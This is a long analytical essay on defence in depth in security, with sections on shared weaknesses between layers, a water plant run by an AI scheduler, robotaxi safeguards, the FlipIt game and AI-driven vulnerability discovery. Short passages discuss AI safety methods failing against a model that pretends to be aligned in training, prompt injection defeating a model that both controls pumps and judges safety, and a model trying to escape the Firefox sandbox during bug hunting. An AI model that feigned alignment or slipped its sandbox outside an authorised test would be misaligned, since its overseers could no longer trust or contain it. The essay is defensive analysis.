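The term "defence in depth" comes from military planning. An army that puts all its troops in one line can lose everything behind it if the enemy breaks through at one point. Holding several positions, one behind another, slows attackers who take the first and gives the defenders time to send reserves. Nuclear engineers adapted the idea to accidents. In a typical reactor, radioactive material has to escape from the metal tubes round the fuel, then the sealed cooling system and then the containment building before it reaches the public. Operators also watch for early signs of trouble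 and keep emergency plans in case the barriers fail.

The psychologist James Reason compared layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up by chance. An attacker, however, looks for a way through.

A second copy of a safeguard adds a layer only against failures that don't affect both copies. If a plant installs two identical firewalls in a row, the second still works when the first one's power supply burns out, but a stolen password or a software flaw that opens the first will probably open the second. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) illustrates this with the internet's 13 root name servers, which hold the top level of its address system. The service survives if any one of them keeps working. Fires at different sites are close to independent, and physically attacking all the sites would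 take about 13 times the effort of attacking one. But a back door in software that all the servers used would let an attacker into all of them with little more effort than getting into one. If corrupting a single server could corrupt the rest, having 13 would be worse than having one, because the attacker could choose the weakest.

### What the layers do

Layers can also differ in function:

- *Prevention* keeps the attacker out, for example with a password or a signature check on new software.
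- *Containment* limits what an intruder can reach. The compartments in DARPA's helicopter did this when the red team controlled the camera software.
- *Detection* tells somebody that something is wrong, ideally before any damage.
- *A safe state* limits the harm while nobody can trust the controller.
- *Recovery* removes the attacker and restores normal service.

Five passwords all serve to prevent access, so a system that relies on them alone has no defence left if an attacker steals all five. Layers with different functions are more likely to fail for different reasons, though they can still share a weakness. They also depend on one another, since an alarm achieves little if nobody can act on it, and staff won't switch to manual operation if no alarm sounds.

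CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide by five US agencies, assumes that an attacker has already got in. Under zero trust, a system does not grant access merely because a request comes from inside the network. The guide calls segmentation, which divides a network into zones, one of the most effective safeguards in industrial plants. It warns that people can bridge an isolated network or misconfigure the boundaries between zones, so a plant still needs monitoring and a recovery plan.

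### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that an attack has to get past three layers, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. This is the usual argument for defence in depth, since three mediocre safeguards seem to make one very good one.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats all three, such as a stolen administrator password. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If $p$ is the chance that a layer fails and $\beta$ is the shared fraction, the chance that all three fail is roughly

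$$P \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^3 = 0.01 + 0.09^3 \approx 0.0107$$

The result is about 1.1%, more than ten times the earlier figure, although each layer is as good as before. The shared cause accounts for over 90% of it. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the result only to 1.0%, while halving the shared fraction would lower it to about 0.6%. A defender with a little more money should therefore usually look for weaknesses the existing layers share before buying another layer.

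Attackers can also try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability 0.1% and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

On average, the attacker needs 1,000 tries. But if the attacker can see which layer stopped an attempt and keep each partial success, each of the three layers takes ten tries on average, for a total of about 30. Similarly, a bicycle lock with three wheels has 1,000 combinations, but a thief who can feel each wheel click into place has to test at most ten positions per wheel.

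This is a good reason to tell an attacker as little as possible about why an attempt failed, as the failed second wiper at the large Polish heat plant suggests. The operator's staff need the full explanation, so the system should record it where an intruder can't read it.

These calculations assume that each try is independent, but a filter that blocks a message today will usually block the same message tomorrow, so the attacker has to change something. A 10% failure rate might also mean that one attacker in ten can beat the layer every time, in which case the other nine gain nothing from 1,000 tries. The figure of 30 also assumes that an attacker who gets past a layer stays past it, so it would be too low if the operator changed the stolen password between tries.

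Above all, the figures assume that nobody notices the failed tries. If the defender detects a fraction $d$ of them and each detection ends the attack, an attacker who keeps partial successes gets through all three layers with probability

$$\left(\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}\right)^3$$

Without detection, a patient attacker always succeeds eventually. Detecting 5% of failed tries cuts the attacker's chance of success to 33%, and detecting 50% cuts it to 0.6%. Much of the value of prevention may therefore come from giving defenders time and evidence to detect the attack, as in military defence in depth.

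Nobody has measured numbers like these for a real water plant or robotaxi. Littlewood and Strigini defend such models anyway, because the models can show which design is better across a wide range of values and let critics see an expert's assumptions.

### Evidence on whether safeguards fail independently

The best-known test of independence did not involve attackers. Some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write several versions of a program, which would then vote on the answer. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all used the same specification and were told not to discuss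 it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted, and was then run on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Versions from different universities also failed together, so the students had not just copied each other. They made similar mistakes because the same parts of the problem were hard for everyone. For example, the program had to recognise when three points lay on a straight line, and more than one programmer remembered that the angle at one of the points could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more versions.

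In the published counts, an average version failed about 700 times in the million tests, and an average pair failed together about 13 times. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. Adding a second version therefore helped far less than independence would predict, but it still cut failures by a factor of more than 50. This result supports defence in depth but weakens the most optimistic claims for it.

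These were random tests, though. An attacker could search for an input that makes both versions fail and use it every time, so the benefit against attackers could be much smaller.

Knight and Leveson's programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and they warned that the result might not extend to other programs. They also said that it did not make the method useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

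Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in running many versions of a program, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But if one language model writes every version, the versions may share mistakes more often than those written by 27 different students did.

### Choosing safeguards with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Strigini apply similar mathematics to two intrusion detectors. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the chance that detector A misses a particular attack $x$, and $\theta_B(x)$ the same for detector B. Let $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be the averages over all the attacks that the system faces. If the detectors fail independently on any given attack, the chance that both miss the next one is

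$$P(\text{both miss}) = Q_A Q_B + \mathrm{cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The last term, the covariance, is positive when attacks that are hard for A to detect tend to be hard for B too. It can also be negative, in which case the pair performs better than it would if A and B were independent.

For example, suppose half of all attacks come through the network and half through the sensors. Detector A misses 1% of network attacks and 19% of sensor attacks, so it misses 10% on average. If detector B has the same strengths and weaknesses, 1.8% of attacks get past both. If B has the opposite ones, only 0.19% do. If the detectors' misses were independent, the figure would be 1%. Each detector misses 10% of attacks on average in all three cases.

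The difference grows once the attacker adapts. An attacker who learns that both detectors are weak on sensors will attack only through the sensors, and 3.6% of those attacks will get past both detectors. The figure stays at 0.19% for the pair with opposite weaknesses, whichever route the attacker chooses.

Littlewood and Strigini call this "tailored diversity". It requires more than keeping two development teams apart or making them use different methods, because the designer has to know which attacks each safeguard tends to miss. A test that reports only an average success rate therefore isn't much help. An attacker may also invent an attack that fits none of the tested categories.

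### Layers made of AI

Many safeguards for AI are AI models or changes to how developers train a model. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far seven AI safety methods might share weaknesses. They note that ten methods that each fail 10% of the time have a one in ten billion chance of all failing together if their failures are independent, but a one in ten chance if their failures are perfectly correlated.

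Researchers compared AI safety methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that only pretends to behave well during training. Three relatively cheap methods, which train the model on feedback from people, another AI or a weaker supervisor, share nearly all their weaknesses because they adjust similar models in similar ways. The two methods with the fewest weaknesses would be much more expensive or reduce performance much more.

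Two moderately expensive methods looked more complementary. In one, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and in the other, developers directly adjust a model's internal activity. Nobody has shown that the two methods work well together.

Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. They did no experiments, and they focus more on models that cause harm by themselves than on outside attackers. Still, the same reasoning suggests that a company should be careful about counting a trained model, an AI reviewer and an AI monitor as three layers. If all three derive from the same base model, an attack on one may work on the others.

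Using different models helps only partly, because an attack designed for one often works on another, although most of the altered signs did not work on commercial cars. A second, different model is therefore probably better than a copy of the first, and a fixed limit on speed or dose, where one exists, is better still.

### Complexity, complacency and cost

One objection to defence in depth is that every new layer gives attackers another target, as the Polish firewalls and the KARR anti-theft device did. Knight and Leveson note that extra components can make a system less reliable overall even when there is no attacker.

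This objection is a good one for some layers, but it doesn't favour relying on just one. A defender can check which new connections, accounts and powers each proposed layer needs. A monitor that only listens to the network adds much less risk than one that can send commands to the equipment. The zero-trust guide recommends choosing monitoring that adds no new points of failure and sending logs out of the plant without giving the receiving computer a way back in. If a safeguard needs broad remote control to do its job, the plant may be safer without it.

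Another objection is that people relax when they think someone or something else will catch a mistake. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. They could create a common-cause failure, each guard might do less because others were on duty, and the organisation might take more risks because it felt protected. Farnam Street quotes Sagan's warning that independence in design "is not necessarily independence in fact".

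Adding a second reviewer could make both reviewers less careful, enough to cancel the benefit of the extra check. If one engineer who reviews changes to a PLC's program catches 90% of the dangerous ones, two equally careful engineers working independently would miss only 1%. But if each relaxes and catches only 65%, together they would miss about 12%, more than the 10% that one careful engineer would miss alone.

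Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that people affect each other's work in ways that redundant machine parts do not, and thought the problem extended to almost any safety-critical or security-critical job. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with more and more guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that the mechanism is possible, but not how common it is in real plants. Managers can reduce the problem by regularly checking each layer separately and by giving people different tasks, such as having one engineer review the program while another tests the shutdown.

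Small operators have the more practical objection that they can't afford all these layers. The zero-trust guide concedes that it can be too expensive to install tools throughout a plant to track every device, or to keep a separate set of equipment for testing patches. It suggests placing sensors at the most important points and asking vendors how they test their patches.

Some useful layers are cheap. A town with two water operators can change default passwords, leave a PLC's switch set to "run", keep a saved copy of its program offline and practise running the pumps by hand. These measures have different functions and do not all depend on one computer. But practice takes staff time, and two people cannot operate every site by hand for weeks. For a longer outage, the town would need outside help or simpler equipment, and funding for either.

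### A water plant with an AI scheduler

Suppose a town's water plant adds a model that schedules its pumps and suggests chlorine doses. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from CISA and eight other agencies, recommends sending data out to such a model without giving it lasting access to the plant. An operator can read the suggestions and enter them by hand. This takes little effort for a decision made a few times a day, and an attacker who takes over the model still has to get a harmful suggestion past the operator.

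The AI guidance recommends keeping a person involved when the model controls equipment directly, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. But a person who approves hundreds of suggestions a day may stop reading them, as Sagan's argument would predict. The PLC should therefore also refuse any dose or pump speed outside a fixed range, whoever requests it.

Containment fails if systems that look separate rely on the same service. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), advice on isolating vital systems published with international partners in July, lists many such services, including user accounts, backups, storage and clocks. If the plant and the town's offices share a directory of accounts, one stolen administrator password may open both. The zero-trust guide advises against connecting plant and office login systems, and recommends separating safety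 systems from ordinary controls.

The isolation advice tells operators to treat every service from a telecoms company as potentially hostile. Poland's private mobile network showed that this is sensible. The advice also recommends encrypting traffic on a dedicated device instead of using the encryption built into industrial equipment. It treats dividing the network only by changing settings on shared equipment as a temporary measure, because an attacker who controls the equipment can change the settings back.

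A plant can disconnect in stages. In the advice's example, an electricity company first blocks remote workers, then remote access by staff on site. Next it cuts the links between its offices and its industrial network, then less important links to other industrial networks, and finally isolates its vital systems completely. The company decides in advance what would trigger each step. It should also test the isolation of all its vital systems, because a test of only some might miss a service they share.

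Isolating a system delays updates, limits what outside experts can see, and forces staff to carry files in on USB sticks, the route that Stuxnet probably used. The computer that checks the sticks for malware may also be out of date. Isolation therefore works better when combined with signed software and careful checks on removable media.

Detection should not depend entirely on the model or the PLC. The AI guidance suggests training staff to check a model's output with other instruments and their own senses. At this plant, staff could test the chlorine with a handheld kit and compare the result with the screen. An attacker who had falsified the PLC's readings could not remotely falsify the test. But a daily test could miss a dangerous dose that lasted an hour, so the plant should still have a continuous alarm with its own sensor.

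The guidance recommends that the plant be able to return to a safe state, either conventional automation or manual control, and set thresholds for doing so. It advises against letting language models make safety decisions because they may be unreliable or invent false information. That reason may weaken, as models have improved considerably since the advice appeared in December 2025. Even if models became very reliable, there would still be a reason to follow the advice, because if the same model runs the pumps and decides when they are unsafe, one successful prompt injection could defeat both the control and the safety check.

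According to the zero-trust guide, shutting down may be the best response to a compromised safety network, because the owner loses money instead of endangering people. The choice is harder for a water plant, because a shutdown can reduce pressure and contaminate the pipes. Running the pumps by hand, as the Minnesota utilities did, is often a better safe state if staff can reach the site in time. A tower holding 600 cubic metres of water would last 12 hours in a town that uses 50 cubic metres an hour. That gives a crew time to arrive and reload a clean program, but only if somebody notices the attack before the tower is nearly empty.

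### A robotaxi's layers

A robotaxi has no tower full of time. Its safe state has to work within seconds and without a driver, so more of its layers have to be software. Each function might have a safeguard like the ones below, but the last column matters as much as the middle one:

| Function | Possible safeguard | What could defeat it along with another layer |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | The car refuses unsolicited connections and installs only signed software | A stolen signing key, if the same key also covers the backup controller |
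| Contain | The brakes and steering accept only authenticated commands, and a separate layer checks each trajectory | A shared computer that lets an attacker alter both the planner and the check |
| Detect | Software compares the camera, lidar, radar and motion sensors | An object that fools the camera and lidar together |
| Reach a safe state | A simple controller brings the car to a stop in a safe place | A camera, power supply or computer that the controller shares with the AI |
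| Recover | Staff collect the car and restore an earlier version of its software | An update channel that the attacker still controls |

Disagreement between two systems can trigger a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 ran two different programs for part of its wing controls and disconnected that system if their outputs differed for too long, since the aircraft could land safely without it. Swedish railway signals near Gothenburg turned red when two programs disagreed. This method works without knowing which program is right, but it fails if both make the same mistake. It also lets an attacker stop a vehicle by misleading only one program. A robotaxi could slow down first and stop only if the disagreement continues, though an attacker might exploit the delay.

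Giving each car separate layers of defence does not make the cars fail independently. Suppose an attack has a 0.1% chance of getting past all the layers in any given car, and the fleet has 3,000 cars. If the cars fail independently, the attack compromises about three of them. If they all run the same software and share the same weakness, there might instead be a 0.1% chance that it compromises all 3,000. The average is still three, but emergency services could probably cope with three stopped or dangerous cars, whereas 3,000 at once could block a city or kill many people.

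A company can reduce this risk by sending each update to a few cars first. If 30 cars receive it a day before the others, a corrupted update that starts misbehaving at once affects only 1% of the fleet. The delay offers much less protection against an update designed to behave normally until every car has installed it. When an update fixes a weakness that attackers are already using, the delay also leaves the other 2,970 cars without the repair for another day.

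## Whether defence can keep pace

A day's delay in repairing a robotaxi fleet matters only if attackers can use the weakness within that day. Whether defenders are fast enough depends on what they are trying to achieve. People who ask if defence can keep pace with attackers may have any of four goals in mind:

- *No successful attacks:* every attempt fails.
- *Repair before exploitation:* defenders fix each weakness before an attacker uses it.
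- *Unprofitable attacks:* some attacks would work, but they cost attackers more than they yield.
- *Bounded harm:* some attacks succeed, but the damage stays within limits that people can live with.

A defender can reach one of these goals and miss the others. Minnesota's water utilities failed to keep attackers out, but most kept the water flowing. A carmaker might repair every reported flaw within a week and still suffer a disaster because of a flaw nobody had reported.

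Defence has already failed if keeping pace means that no attack succeeds. The security company Waterfall counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. That is a small number for the whole world, but the count can't include attacks that victims mistook for breakdowns.

### The FlipIt game

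An attacker who wants lasting control of a system may take it over, lose it when the owner cleans up, and take it over again. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this contest as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a computer, a password or a whole network. Either can move at any time, and a move always takes control. The attacker moves by breaking in, and the defender moves by cleaning up, for example by reinstalling the software. Neither side sees the other's moves, so the defender finds out that the attacker had control only by taking it back. Each player's score is the time spent in control minus the cost of their moves.

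In the simplest version, both sides move at regular intervals from a random starting point. Suppose the attacker moves $a$ times a year and the defender $d$ times, with the attacker no faster than the defender. The chance of a break-in between one clean-up and the next is then $a/d$. A break-in is equally likely at any point in that interval, so on average it gives the attacker half of it. The attacker therefore holds the system for this fraction of the time:

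$$\frac{a}{d} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{a}{2d}$$

If the attacker moves more often than the owner, the same reasoning with the roles reversed shows that the attacker holds the system for a fraction $1 - d/(2a)$ of the time. If an attacker breaks in once a year and the owner resets the system every month, the attacker holds it about 4% of the time. If the attacker breaks in every month and the owner resets it every 18 months, the attacker holds it about 97% of the time.

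The game also shows when attacks stop paying. If a break-in costs the attacker as much as $k$ years of control are worth, the attacker's yearly profit is

$$\frac{a}{2d} - ka = a\left(\frac{1}{2d} - k\right)$$

This is negative whenever $d$ is greater than $1/(2k)$, however often the attacker moves. For example, if a break-in costs as much as 10 days of control are worth, the attacker does best to give up when the owner resets the system more often than every 20 days. If AI cut the cost of a break-in to one day of control, the owner would have to reset more often than every two days to deter attacks.

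Resetting every two days could be feasible for a server that its owner can rebuild automatically from a clean copy, but few water plants could reload their PLCs that often. If each side chooses the pace that serves it best given the other's pace, and a reset takes ten times the resources of a break-in, the defender controls the system only 5% of the time. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise owners to design systems that take few resources to reset.

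They also warn against resetting on a predictable schedule, because an attacker who learns it can break in just after each reset and keep control nearly all the time. A plant that reloads its controllers on the first Monday of every month would get much less protection than the formula suggests, and random intervals would be better.

### Where the game misleads

Patching a machine closes the hole an intruder used but may not remove the intruder. Van Dijk and colleagues note that after a zero-day attack, reinstalling the machine's software will return control to the defender, whereas patching will not. Even reinstalling achieves little if it brings back the default password, since the attacker can then return with almost no effort.

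The model also assumes that the attacker wants to stay in control, which its designers distinguish from a one-time mission. Controlling a plant for 4% of the year means controlling it for about 15 days, but an attacker who wants to wreck a turbine may need only minutes. Resets help against such an attacker mainly by interrupting preparations.

The intruders at the smaller Polish heat plant explored its network for a week before they stopped the PLCs. If an attacker needs seven days inside and arrives at a random time, a full reset every 30 days would interrupt only 23% of attacks, while a reset every seven days would interrupt practically all of them. This assumes that the attacker has to start again after each reset, but someone who has already copied the plant's diagrams would need less time on the next visit.

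### How long weaknesses stay open

To repair a weakness before attackers use it, defenders have to keep the exposure window short. This window runs from when attackers can first exploit the weakness until it is fixed in the systems in use. It includes the time needed to write the fix, test it, pass it from supplier to manufacturer, and install it. Published figures usually cover only one of these stages.

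Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2025), in *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software*, measured how long the first stage took for 180 flaws in car chip software. Programmers fixed most flaws of the most common types within one to four months, but a few took 10 or 11 months. Fixes for audio software mostly took one to two months. Fixes for the Wi-Fi software, which had more flaws than any other part and which an attacker can reach by radio, took from a day to about a year.

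These times run from the publication of a flaw to the appearance of the corrected code in a public repository. If the correction was written before publication, the time runs from writing it to merging it. Either way, the count stops before the carmaker has tested the new code or any car has received it. Volkswagen's 18-month repair of the ID.4 suggests how much longer the whole process can take. The study covers only the 180 of 1,113 flaws with public source code, so repair times for closed software may differ.

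Attackers have become faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports findings from VulnCheck, a firm that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use. Among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from publication to first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports a claim by Synack, a security testing company, that this time has shrunk to hours. Both may be right if Synack is describing the quickest attacks and VulnCheck the typical one.

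Attackers exploit some flaws too early for any repair to arrive in time. Of the flaws VulnCheck newly listed in the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited 23.4% on or before the day of publication. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reported shares of 23.6% in 2024 and almost 29% in 2025, so there is no clear trend. Some of these flaws were not really zero-days, because the maker had announced them before they got an official entry.

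Ordinary companies have also become faster at repairing flaws. Synack's figures show that the average repair time fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, though they cover companies that pay for continuous testing, which are probably quicker than most. Comparable averages for operational technology are hard to find, but NIST's account of outages booked weeks ahead and equipment kept for 10 to 15 years suggests that repairs there take much longer.

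Suppose that every unpatched machine has the same chance of being patched each day, and that an attack arrives on day 80. If the average wait is 38 days, 12% of the machines will still be vulnerable, compared with 86% if the average wait is 18 months.

However, faster patching would not have prevented many of the recent attacks on infrastructure, because they relied on default passwords, which patches don't fix. A PLC connected to the internet with its original password is exposed from the day it is installed until somebody notices.

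### Shorter deadlines

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately and publish the details after a fixed time. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company will cut this time in January 2027 from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Google's Project Zero, which also searches for flaws, will go from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026).

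Anthropic's reason is that if one AI model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It gives no figure for how often this happens. If the chance of somebody else finding a flaw were 10% a month, they would find it within 30 days in 10% of cases, within 90 days in 27%, and within 18 months in 85%. At that rate, keeping a flaw secret for as long as it takes to repair some machines would be mostly futile.

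A short deadline puts pressure on makers who could act faster, but it doesn't bring forward a plant's next planned shutdown. Anthropic accepts that flaws in critical infrastructure can't always be fixed in 30 or 45 days and promises to agree on a timetable with the vendor. Even then, releasing a patch gives attackers some help, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Owners who install the patch at once are safer, but those who have to wait may be in more danger than before.

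### Whether the flaws will run out

Much of the optimism about AI and security comes from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox during 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was then unreleased, found 271 of the bugs fixed in a single Firefox release. Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 high severity. Two of the bugs Mozilla described were 15 and 20 years old.

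Earlier AI tools had produced many plausible but false bug reports. Mozilla's system had the model write and run a test for each suspected bug, so it could discard any it could not reproduce. People still had to do much of the rest, with more than 100 contributing code and others sorting reports and testing the fixes.

One of the 271 bugs would not usually be enough to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, a restricted process meant to contain an intruder. An attacker usually needs several bugs in sequence. Mozilla also rates each bug by its symptoms, without building an attack to check whether it can be exploited. In the logs, the model repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox with a method that human researchers had used before. These attempts failed because Mozilla had responded to those researchers by changing the design to block the whole method instead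 of fixing one bug at a time.

Mozilla argues in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders can now win "decisively". Attackers used to have an advantage because automated tools missed many bugs that a skilled person could find. An attacker could spend months looking for one such bug, while defenders lacked the resources to look for them all. If AI makes every bug easy to find, that advantage shrinks. Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, and concluded that "the defects are finite".

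The political scientists Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe had made a more general version of this argument in 2019, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* They argued that when both sides invest more, attackers may gain at first and defenders later. Software flaws were one of their examples. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has $N$ flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability $p$, and the two searches are independent. Defenders repair a fraction $f$ of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. The number of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is then

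$$N p\,(1 - f p)$$

For a program with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Share of found flaws repaired in time | Each side finds 10% | Each side finds 50% | Each side finds 90% | Each side finds all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 28 | 17 | 10 |
| 30% | 10 | 43 | 66 | 70 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, better searching helps attackers at first but eventually leaves them no flaws to exploit. Every improvement in searching helps attackers, however, if defenders repair less than half of what they find. The finite stock of flaws therefore helps defenders only if they can repair the software quickly.

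The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because two sides using similar AI models will tend to find the same flaws. A defender who searches first can therefore remove many of the flaws that an attacker would have found. But the calculation also leaves out new flaws, which makes it too optimistic. Programmers keep adding code, and AI writes more and more of it. Mozilla itself warns that software could become too complex for people to understand, with bugs multiplying as fast as AI can find them.

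### The count for 2026

VulnCheck counted 100,222 published flaws for 2026 in the public register by 13 November, about twice the total for 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). FIRST, a forum of security teams, had a median forecast of about 59,000 for the whole year, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to AI.

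The share of published flaws that attackers are known to exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, which is reassuring for anyone deciding what to patch first. But when the total has doubled, a steady share would mean twice as many exploited flaws. VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws has grown more slowly than that, with 884 in all of 2025 and nearly 500 in the first half of 2026. The share and the count are hard to reconcile exactly, partly because attackers often exploit flaws published years earlier.

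Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, deliberately omits the ratio of one count to the other. More organisations are now allowed to issue register entries, so the number published has grown partly for administrative reasons. The 1.4% figure also depends on somebody noticing each attack, which is less likely in a plant that keeps few logs.

So far, attackers do not seem to favour flaws found with AI. VulnCheck's report on the first half of the year attributed the discovery of 1,061 flaws to AI, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the report, thought AI was more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

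### Reported but not repaired

Garrity is much less impressed with what happens after AI finds a flaw. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners search important software for flaws, and Anthropic keeps a public ledger of those it has found in open-source projects. By 2 November 2026, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 as reported but not yet fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that in the preceding two months, Anthropic's models produced nearly 12,000 new findings, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

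Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives a better figure, with known fixes released for 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to 680 projects, or about 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this larger number includes fixes from maintainers who never replied to the report, whereas VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed". It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its critique by advertising its own products.

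The trend also looks better on the broader count. In June, the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cited 1,596 reported flaws from the same dashboard, of which 97, or about 6%, had been patched. Many of the later reports were only weeks old in November, so a low share of fixes does not prove that maintainers had given up on them. But some serious flaws had gone unfixed past Anthropic's 90-day limit, and the company gave their maintainers another 30 days.

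Some of the reports may not need a fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside check, often because the maintainers had asked for every report. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited a decision. Sorting reports like these takes time that maintainers could spend on repairs.

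The ledger also leaves out most of what AI has found for defenders. Anthropic's Glasswing partners, which include large software companies, found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Outsiders can't tell how many the companies have repaired. Finding flaws has become easier more quickly than fixing them has. Mozilla's experience suggests that a well-staffed company can repair hundreds in a month, but the ledger suggests that volunteers often can't.

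### From a browser to a machine

Firefox is close to the ideal case for a defender. Mozilla has the source code, employs people who understand it, and can send users a new version over the internet several times a month. In the table's terms, Mozilla repairs nearly everything it finds. A robotaxi company is in a similar position with the software it writes itself, so Mozilla's optimism may well apply to that software too.

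Fixes can be slow to reach equipment that contains other people's code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate a website. The library's developers fixed it, but every manufacturer that built the library into a product then had to release its own update, and every owner had to install it. Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws does not show how widely the patches have been installed. Its list also includes a serious flaw in open62541, a library that industrial machines use to exchange data. Installing a patch on those machines may have to wait for a planned shutdown.

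Many weaknesses of machines lie in their design rather than in programming errors. The CAN bus, for example, was designed without authentication, so a scanner that looks for programming errors would find nothing wrong with it. Fixing such a weakness means changing the design and then every unit that uses it. Anthropic names changes to a shared specification as another case where 30 days may not be enough.

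The argument that defence can keep pace is weakest for learned models. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and check that the bug is gone, but a driving model that misreads a sign has no faulty line to correct. Retraining may correct its response to that sign but also change its response to others. AI can help defenders search for misleading signs before attackers find them, but nobody has shown that such a search would ever find them all.

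Using AI to search for flaws should help machines most before they are sold. If Mozilla misses a flaw this month, it can release a patch next month, but a flaw that leaves the factory in a PLC may stay in service for 15 years. Mozilla plans to have AI check each change to Firefox as programmers submit it, and a PLC maker could do the same. The benefit would reach plants slowly, though. If PLCs last 15 years and owners replace them at an even rate, two thirds of those in service five years from now are already installed.

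Owners of old equipment can still shorten the exposure window without changing the equipment. The Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington told TechTarget that companies should remove every connection into their industrial network that they don't need and put a firewall on each of the rest. A utility might do this in days while it waits for a shutdown to patch its PLCs. But attackers often target firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network, which were the most frequently exploited products in VulnCheck's count for 2025. The attackers got into the Polish wind and solar farms through one such device at each site. Firewalls therefore need prompt updates, though these are easier to install than updates to a running pump controller.

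### Cheaper attacks

Before AI, Mozilla tried to make attacks on Firefox rare rather than eliminate them. It wanted them to be so expensive that only attackers with nearly unlimited budgets could afford them, and too valuable for those attackers to waste on minor targets. AI threatens this strategy of making attacks cost more than they yield. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic's security team reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for roughly $2,000 each.

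These were flaws that somebody had already disclosed, in software that is easy to obtain and study. An attack on a plant also requires access to its network and often knowledge of what its valves do. Still, cheaper preparation could weaken a kind of protection that unusual plants have enjoyed. If an attack costs $C$ to develop and $c$ to carry out against each of $n$ similar targets, each target has to be worth at least

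$$\frac{C}{n} + c$$

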